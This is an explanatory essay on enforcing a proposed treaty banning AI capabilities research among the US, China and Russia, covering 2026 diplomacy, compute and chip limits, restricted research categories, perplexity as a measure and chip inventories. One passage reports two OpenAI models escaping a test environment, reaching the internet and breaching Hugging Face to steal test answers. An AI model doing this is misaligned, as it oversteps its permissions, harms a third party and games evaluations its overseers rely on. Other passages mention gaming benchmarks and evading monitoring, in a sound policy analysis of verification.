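# Enforcing a Treaty Against AI Capabilities Research Among the United States, China and Russia: Verification and Military Security

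## The proposed ban and where the three governments stand

The proposed treaty would require the United States, China and Russia to stop making the most advanced AI more capable. It would ban capabilities research, meaning research that aims to make AI systems more able or cheaper to build. Safety research could mostly continue, as could work on using existing systems. No government has signed such a treaty. The main draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

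Supporters of the ban think companies may soon build superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They also think that nobody knows how to control it and that it could kill everyone. Many people reject these claims, but the practical problem with a treaty is much the same whether or not one accepts them. Governments that distrust one another would each have to give up something valuable, and each would want good evidence that the others had given it up too. The methods for getting that evidence are called verification.

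### Compute, algorithms and data

A current AI model is a huge collection of numbers called weights. During training, chips run data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model does its task well. Inference means running the trained model to answer a question or do a job. The same chips can be used for training and inference. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

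Progress at the frontier has three inputs. The easiest to count is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (a round figure chosen for illustration) would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days, which is why large training runs happen in large buildings. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so ten thousand would cost somewhat more than $300 million.

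The second input is algorithms, the methods for building and training a model, which determine how much ability a developer gets out of each FLOP. The third is data, which consists of the text, code, images and worked solutions that the model learns from. Neither requires large buildings or a large supply of electricity.

This makes it hard to limit progress by limiting one input. Suppose a treaty caps only compute. Let C be the FLOP in a training run and A the efficiency of the algorithms, set to 1 on the day the treaty takes effect. What the run achieves depends roughly on the product, E = C × A, which researchers call effective compute. If C stays fixed and A doubles every year (an invented rate), then after five years A is 2⁵ = 32, and a run of the permitted size does what would have taken 32 times as much compute on the first day. Scher and colleagues give no such figure, but they expect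 the same trend, with models trained at their proposed limit becoming more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect.

A treaty that froze algorithms but ignored chips would also leave a gap, because a state could run today's methods on ten times the hardware. Data can also transfer ability between developers. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers and gains much of the stronger model's skill without repeating the work behind it. At least one leading laboratory takes this route seriously. Over the summer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" (Willison, 2026).

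A newer gap in the ban may be the worst. A treaty would presumably allow inference, and models can now do research when they are run. According to company research described in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026), by June 2026 Claude was producing most of the new code that Anthropic added to its own software. Monitoring only human researchers would miss any forbidden research that permitted models can do by themselves.

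### Four bargains that go by the name of "slowdown"

Public discussion of slowing AI conflates at least four different agreements. A hypothetical laboratory plans to train a model next spring with ten times the compute of its last one.

1. Under a ban on capabilities research, the laboratory may not do the run, and its staff may not spend the meantime inventing better training methods either. Inspectors have to look for an activity, some of which needs only a few people and a modest number of chips.
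2. Under a cap on capability, it may go ahead as long as the finished model stays below an agreed level of ability. The snag is that nobody can read a model's ability off a training plan. In practice such a cap becomes either a test of a model that already exists or a limit on compute with a margin for ignorance.
3. Under an agreed slower pace, it does the run later, or in smaller steps, with time in between for safety work. Capability keeps rising. The parties argue about speed, and there is no line that they have to hold for decades.
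4. Under mutual warning of large training runs, it does the run in spring exactly as planned, and its government tells the others beforehand. Nobody gives up anything except surprise.

The four deals differ greatly in what a state could gain by cheating. If the deal only requires states to give warning, a state that keeps quiet gains a few months of secrecy. If everyone else has stopped altogether, a state that continues in secret may end up as the sole owner of a much stronger AI. The ban therefore requires the most verification of the four, and evidence that would be good enough for a warning system may fall far short for a ban. Because the deals differ in this way, support for one is weak evidence of support for another, which matters when interpreting the record of 2026.

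Scher and colleagues combine a ban on research with a limit on the size of training runs, for the reason the arithmetic above suggests. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other powers later, and would aim to bring in nearly every country. The agreement would stop large training runs, research that advances toward superintelligence, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI, small training runs would be unrestricted, and medium-sized ones would be allowed under monitoring. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, inspections may expose secrets, industry and financial markets would take losses, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They also acknowledge that "there does not yet exist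 the political will" for the agreement, and offer the text as something to have ready. Their draft does not make Russia a founding member of the council, so a treaty among the three powers would already depart from it.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on it, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. By July the two sides were planning talks for September, which would be the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 24 July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said Beijing was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus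 on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026).

On 28 July, employees of the leading American AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives an early count of the signatures in its title. There were more than 1,200 a day later, and Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They want the option to slow down, but do not ask anyone to do so now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

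The timing was partly due to an accident. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. This frightened many people at the AI labs, but no lab could comfortably slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all slow down rather than that all race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. Trustworthy verification helps because it lets each party slow down on the condition that the others do too.

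In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The steps need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the danger.

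This is the slower-pace bargain, and Amodei says explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. The later essay adds a proposal for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and recommends that the United States keep its export controls on China while it negotiates. Amodei has a stake in the outcome, since his company sells frontier models, and he presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without losing either commercial advantage or the American lead. Still, he opposes the ban even though he is among the industry's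 most prominent advocates of slowing down.

Xi came to Washington in the last week of September. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Supporters of a ban use the term more narrowly, so a treaty drafter would have to be careful with it.) Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

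In September, the United States and China agreed only to talk. The incident channel comes closest to a bargain in which each side warns the other, but it does not cover planned training runs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

On 29 September, within days of Xi's departure, Trump and six American firms signed an accord. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Washington was considering whether to give it legal force. The accord is domestic and does not bind China or Russia.

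Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This was the meeting's one new outcome on AI, and it covers how armed forces use AI but does not restrict research. The two sides also agreed to map out an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase that refers to the relationship as a whole. The Korea Times had taken the November deadline for the promised exchange to refer to the Shenzhen meeting itself. If so, the exchange may have been a conversation between the leaders rather than a working session of specialists.

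The next occasion for talks is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a volume Global Governance Media prepared for the meeting, lists "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation" among its themes, wording that promotes the technology. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi still have mostly commercial matters to settle, including tariff cuts and the fate of the tariff truce. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the hosts had cut back the formal agenda by the summer. None of this points to a negotiation over limits on research.

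### What each capital says about binding limits

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the APEC meeting to oppose global rules that he said could constrain AI. He had taken a similar position in September, when he played down the need to slow development and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). At the end of that month, he offered AI companies terms that Basu (2026) summarizes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The one limit on AI that the administration does accept is on what China can buy.

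Beijing's language is warmer. At Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had said much the same in Washington, where the Chinese readout also proposed joint work against misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). But Xi attached no limit on research to the aim of human control, and a government can hold that aim while pushing capabilities as hard as it can. Meanwhile, Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear of losing the race and expected more American curbs on Chinese AI to follow, according to Asia Times (2026), which also mentions the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. An audience that shares this view would probably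 see an American offer of a research ban as another curb.

Russia's position is the least clear of the three. It is party to neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Vladimir Putin was due to join Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a rare three-way meeting, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026), but attending would not commit Russia to anything on AI research. Treaty designers should treat Russian consent as an open question and be wary of assuming that Moscow would follow Beijing.

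Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the two governments that are talking both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that both have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### Who has the models and the chips

The United States leads in frontier models, and China is a close second. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate is a year old, and the gap may have narrowed since. They also estimated that if both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next closest developer would reach the frontier in a couple of years. They don't name that developer, but the estimate puts Russia at least that far behind, which suggests that Russia matters to a treaty for reasons other than its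 current models.

The American advantage looks larger in chips. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, is the most advanced AI chip that China may buy under licence. He added that Chinese firms had ordered few of them as they tried to build their own supply, and that they were "probably many years behind". AsiaOne's report shows that he was defending his government's export policy, so his estimate deserves some caution. The low number of orders is also weak evidence, since orders could be low whether Chinese buyers were short of options or had decided to stop depending on an American supplier.

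These facts show how the countries rank, but not what percentage of the world's AI compute each has. To calculate percentages, the negotiators would first have to agree on which chips count towards a country's total: those on its soil, those its companies own, or those its companies use over the internet in a third country. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. A treaty that counted only chips on national territory would leave those rented chips out of China's total.

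The ranking also affects what each party would give up. Under a common ceiling, the leader has to stop advancing while the others may continue until they reach it, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. Amodei's plan would try to preserve that lead. China could therefore prefer the ban to Amodei's plan, although it would also have to give up the prospect of overtaking the United States at the frontier.

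## Writing a prohibition that can be checked

A common limit needs wording that American, Chinese and Russian inspectors would apply the same way. "No progress toward superintelligence" would not work, because people disagree about which work counts as such progress. Scher and colleagues therefore forbid things that an inspector has some hope of recognising: large training runs, big clusters of chips outside monitored buildings, and certain kinds of research. The limits on training and chips are numerical and fairly clear, but the research rules present most of the difficulty.

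### The limits on training and chips

The draft sorts training runs by their total FLOP.

| Size of the run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report to anyone | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval beforehand and monitoring during the run | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than two years |

The times are based on the assumption that the chips calculate in a low-precision format and sustain half their top speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic.

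In the middle band, a developer would submit its training code and a FLOP estimate, and would give officials supervised access to the training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. A treaty that includes Russia would have to settle whether a Russian inspector gets the same veto. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. This list may be the most practical device in the draft, because an inspector could object to an unlisted method without having to prove that it is dangerous.

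A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. Without it, a developer could add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of training to an old model without exceeding the main limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many of them are public. A treaty cannot recall those weights, but it can forbid further training of them above the 10²³ FLOP limit.

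The chip rule backs up the training rule. The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's performance relative to one Nvidia H100. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, one that its government has reported to the inspectors and opened to monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second join them, or if they work together on a job. An owner who spread 64 chips over four linked flats would still be breaking the rule. Someone who obeyed the chip rule but ignored the training rule would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

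The draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would push new training far below current practice. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much, and gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI released, used about five times as much. There seem to be no reliable public compute figures for the frontier runs of 2026, so the following estimate is only rough. Scher and colleagues mention data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. If a company trained on 100,000 of them for 100 days (an invented duration) at the speed assumed in the table, it would use about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 860 times the limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below current practice, since it forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

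Scher and colleagues chose the number because they expected models below it to be safe with mid-2025 algorithms and wanted a buffer against better ones. They call their thresholds guesses.

### Why the compute limit needs a research limit

The buffer does not last long. Scher and colleagues rely on a historical estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 10²⁴ × 3³, or 2.7 × 10²⁵, FLOP today.

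To hold capability constant, the treaty would have to lower the limit by the same factor of three each year. After about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3), the limit would have fallen a hundredfold. The strict limit would then be 10²² FLOP, which 16 unmonitored chips can perform in a week. The chip limit would also have to fall, from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than one after about two and a half years, and inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

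The limit has arguably begun to lose its effect already. DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took four times as much training compute as the limit allows. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model has kept falling by a factor of three each year, developers have been able to match it within the limit since the spring of 2026, about 15 months after its release.

The threefold rate is an average, and progress has been uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold on its own, which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The recent pace may also be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports on an assessment of Anthropic's progress by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models. Most of the METR staff involved thought that Anthropic was likely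 improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. That judgement concerns overall capabilities, which depend on compute as well as algorithms, and most of the evidence is not public. But a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration. Nobody has measured whether the algorithmic trend alone has doubled its pace, but if it had, to ninefold a year, the hundredfold fall would take 2.1 years.

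A compute limit without a research limit therefore delays progress by a few years. Developers can also search for better algorithms using far less compute than a frontier training run needs, so the limit on training would not stop the search.

### What Article VIII restricts

An earlier web version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the longer list. Its *Article VIII* names five kinds of restricted research:

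1. improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that make models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use;
2. methods for training across many scattered sites, or on consumer hardware;
3. approaches to AI other than machine learning;
4. advances in manufacturing AI chips or their parts;
5. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Better training methods and new approaches to AI would raise capability directly. Better chips and training spread across many sites matter mainly because they would make violations harder to find. A data centre with more efficient chips, for example, draws less power for the same work, so it is easier to hide.

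The later text by Scher and colleagues lists four kinds of prohibited research. It moves other approaches to AI into the opening sentence, and it narrows the clause on training methods to improvements that would "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute required. It also exempts research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, that does not advance general abilities. These changes allow a lot of harmless work, but they make the inspector's job harder. Two honest experts can disagree about whether a saving of 30 percent is dramatic, and a government that wants to cheat will have its own experts to argue that its research is allowed.

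Both versions divide restricted research into controlled and banned research. Scientists could continue controlled research as long as their government monitored it and opened it to the agreement's research office. Banned research (the later text calls it "prohibited") would have to stop, and states could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The articles do not assign topics to either category. They leave that to the research office, which could change the assignments later. This flexibility is necessary because nobody can list future inventions in advance, but it means governments would agree to the procedure before knowing what research it would restrict.

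### Four hard cases

Suppose an engineer finds a way to run a finished model twice as fast without changing its weights. The discovery looks legal, because the definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes methods that do not change a trained model, such as better prompts. But in their commentary, Scher and colleagues count advances in inference algorithms among the progress that the ban must cover, which is inconsistent with the definition.

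Cheaper inference also makes training cheaper, because in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at a task and receives rewards for the good ones. One possible rule would allow developers to use a faster inference method to serve customers but forbid it in training. Inspectors could look for it in the code of any training run above 10²² FLOP.

**A safety technique that also raises capability.** Reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and it also teaches them to be honest and harmless, as Jared Kaplan of Anthropic explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Article VIII restricts methods based on what they do, regardless of the researcher's motive. That is the right choice for a treaty, because any laboratory can describe its motive as safety, but it also restricts some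 real safety work. The controlled category seems well suited to such work because it lets the research continue where other governments can see it and keeps the method off the approved list until they agree to its use.

A narrow medical model, such as one that finds tumours in scans, is easy to classify, at least under the later text. Application research is exempt, and the agreement's technical body may authorise a medical training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A "medical" model is harder to classify if a company builds it by training a general model on textbooks, case notes and reasoning exercises, because that training could improve the model at everything else as well as medicine. An inspector would want to see the training data and test the finished model on law or programming. If it had improved at those too, the exemption should not apply.

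**A new chip design** is the clearest of the four cases, since a faster or more efficient AI chip is restricted whatever its purpose. But Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so a designer of graphics processors for games could end up doing restricted work. New chips with built-in features that let inspectors monitor them would help enforce the treaty, so its drafters should explicitly allow engineers to add such features as long as the chip does not get faster.

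### The objection from free inquiry

A ban on research would stop people from following up ideas and delay any good those ideas might have done. Scher and colleagues do not dispute this. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it, but they argue that it is necessary. Their reasons are the threefold trend, the sudden jumps, and the fear that another approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would no longer help. They hope the damage outside AI can be negligible, but concede that the restriction may have to be fairly broad within the field.

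They also point to precedents, which are mixed. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment of its creation, even when a private person produced it. The courts have not settled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996, the United States also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists themselves agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. This is the most encouraging precedent for anyone who wants scientists' consent, but the guidelines were voluntary and covered a much smaller share of their field than Article VIII would cover of AI research.

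The argument from necessity is strong if one accepts that further progress could kill everyone, but it is much less useful to a doctoral student who needs to know whether her thesis will be legal in two years. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body could redraw the boundaries of restricted research immediately, and the change could stand for thirty days before the governments had to confirm it. The draft does require the research office to answer researchers' questions. Making those answers public, and binding for a fixed period, would remove some of the fear without weakening enforcement much.

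### Should the treaty also restrict existing models?

The treaty leaves people free to keep using existing AI because Scher and colleagues explicitly assume that the halt comes before AI can automate AI research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They cite forecasts that AI research will be automated sometime between 2028 and 2033. If a model could already do that research, they write, the treaty would have to control inference as well as training, and would need more invasive measures.

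By late 2026 the assumption holds only in part. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes reasoning models that can already "carry out research projects". Based on internal results, he expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, within a few years, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *An Alien Mind*. Claude's share of Anthropic's coding also suggests that AI development is becoming more automated. However, Kaplan treats self-improvement without human oversight as something still to be avoided, and Pachocki's forecast also places it in the future. Both are company scientists describing their own products, but they have seen results that outsiders have not. Current models therefore speed up AI research a good deal but do not yet run it alone, and a treaty signed now would be late by its drafters' own standard.

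Part of the gap is in the wording. Article VIII obliges each state to prevent prohibited research by "any entity" in its jurisdiction, and a lawyer could argue about whether a model is an entity. The drafters could easily add that work done by a model counts as work done by whoever runs it. Checking compliance is harder, because an inspector may be able to tell that a chip is doing inference but not whether the model is drafting insurance letters or inventing a better training algorithm.

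The mildest remedy would make companies screen requests to their models and refuse to help with restricted research. Companies already screen for attempts to make biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive this screening is. Screening also fails when the state that runs the model is cheating. A stronger rule would allow the most capable models to run only in declared facilities, with records that inspectors can sample. The strongest would withdraw those models and leave older ones in service, which would take away tools people and firms already depend on. None of these measures would control a publicly released model that can run on a few chips.

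Judging by the evidence from 2026, a ban that left inference entirely unrestricted would have a serious gap. Drafters should probably require at least declared facilities and sampled records for models that can do research for hours without help. As a fallback, the draft requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot establish that the chips are doing only permitted work.

### Could something other than compute be the yardstick?

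Scher and colleagues use compute only as a stand-in for ability, because an inspector can estimate FLOP before training begins.

The obvious alternative is to limit benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, so it measures ability more directly, but only after training. A developer facing a limit also has a strong incentive to make its model score badly. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports Pachocki's complaint that benchmarks go stale within months of release.

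A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. But someone must judge the argument, and judges appointed by rival governments may disagree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Safety cases are better suited to deciding when to end a ban than to enforcing it. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, had built up a record of success over years, among other conditions. A safety case would be a sensible way to present that record.

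The newest candidate is perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it on 22 November as a measure for comparing developers. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came at place i, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e to the power L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss, or log-perplexity, of about 1.39. Lower is better.

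overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in full.

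Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the measure on 30 November. They proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improved, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They proposed a slower pace, not a ban, but a ban could use the same measure.

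Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his figures.

- Loss misses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
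- Developers could cheat cheaply, by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able.
- A limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

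Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He works for OpenAI's competitor, and his capability index is as private as OpenAI's data. Still, OpenAI's published scores support his first point. Mowshowitz notes that they changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In those years models learned to reason through long problems, and a limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress.

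For a treaty, comparing scores across developers may be a worse problem. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token, as Davidmanheim observes. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. They predict the passage equally well, yet their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI measures its scores on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Chinese inspectors could not repeat that test unless OpenAI handed over the code, and a developer that knew the test text could train on it.

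Officials enforcing a ban could still use perplexity as a warning sign. The draft entitles them to copies of models from runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They could score those models on secret text and compare the results with what runs of that size achieved before the treaty. A model that predicted text much better than its compute should allow would suggest that someone had found a better algorithm. A careful cheat could make the model score worse, as Kaplan warns, so a normal result would prove little. The test also works only on models that inspectors know about, so they first have to find the chips.

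## Counting AI chips and finding hidden data centres

Inspectors will never account for every AI chip in the world, so they need to know how many missing chips would be dangerous. The answer depends on how fast a chip works during training. Assume that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of its top speed in the number format that developers have commonly used for training. A run of F FLOP on n chips then takes

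t = F / (n × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

The power figures below are based on a round 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which includes the chip's share of the power used by the server, network and cooling.

| Hidden H100s | Size of the run | Time needed | Power drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10²⁴ FLOP | About 5 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 80 | 10²⁴ FLOP | About a year | 110 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | About 29 days | 1.4 megawatts |
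| 10,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | About 3 days | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 290 days | 140 megawatts |

The earlier figure of two years for 16 chips assumes a lower-precision format, which would divide all the times in this table by about 2.5.

Exceeding the strict limit takes very few chips. Eighty H100s would be enough. They would have cost about $2.5 million in 2025, and a count of the world's chips would not reliably show that they were missing. But the resulting model would be much weaker than models people could still legally use. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is far more worrying because it is about the size of a 2026 frontier run, by the rough estimate given earlier. A covert project (forbidden work at sites nobody has reported to the inspectors) would need about 79,000 H100s to finish such a run within a year.

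The project would need fewer chips over time if it kept improving its algorithms. At the historical rate of threefold improvement a year, the number needed would fall from 79,000 to about 2,900 after three years. This is a pessimistic case, because a small secret team would probably progress more slowly than the whole open field has. Still, it suggests that inspectors should worry about a hidden stock of tens of thousands of chips when the treaty starts, and perhaps a few thousand some years later. They also have to worry about hidden chips that aren't used for training, because a covert project could use them to run existing models as researchers.

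### The first inventory

The count would start with a baseline declaration. Each government would order owners to report the model, serial number and location of every AI chip they own, and would pass the list to the inspectors. The inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could do this immediately if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

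Inspectors would also need records to compare with the declaration. For each country they would calculate

missing = made + imported − exported − scrapped − found.

Factory output, Nvidia's invoices, server makers' shipping lists and customs data would supply most of these numbers, and site visits would supply the last.

Inspectors could miss only a small share of a country's chips before the missing ones were enough for a frontier run. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, implies that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China had about 2 million. According to the Institute for Progress in Washington, roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which would be about 16 million H100-equivalents. The 79,000 chips needed for a year-long frontier run are therefore about 4 percent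 of China's stock but only about 0.5 percent of the American stock. Chinese inspectors in the United States would need a much more exact count than American inspectors in China, and they would start with worse access to the sales records, which mostly belong to American companies.

A recent attempt to reconcile chip imports with an audit found a large discrepancy. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). By Epoch AI's count, the other 50,000 were equivalent to 111,000 H100s, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 260 days.

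Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later announced that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A year after the audit, outsiders still cannot tell whether those 50,000 chips are in China or in storage in Southeast Asia. Nvidia also had a conflict of interest because it was checking one of its own large customers, so a treaty should give this work to someone with no sales at stake.

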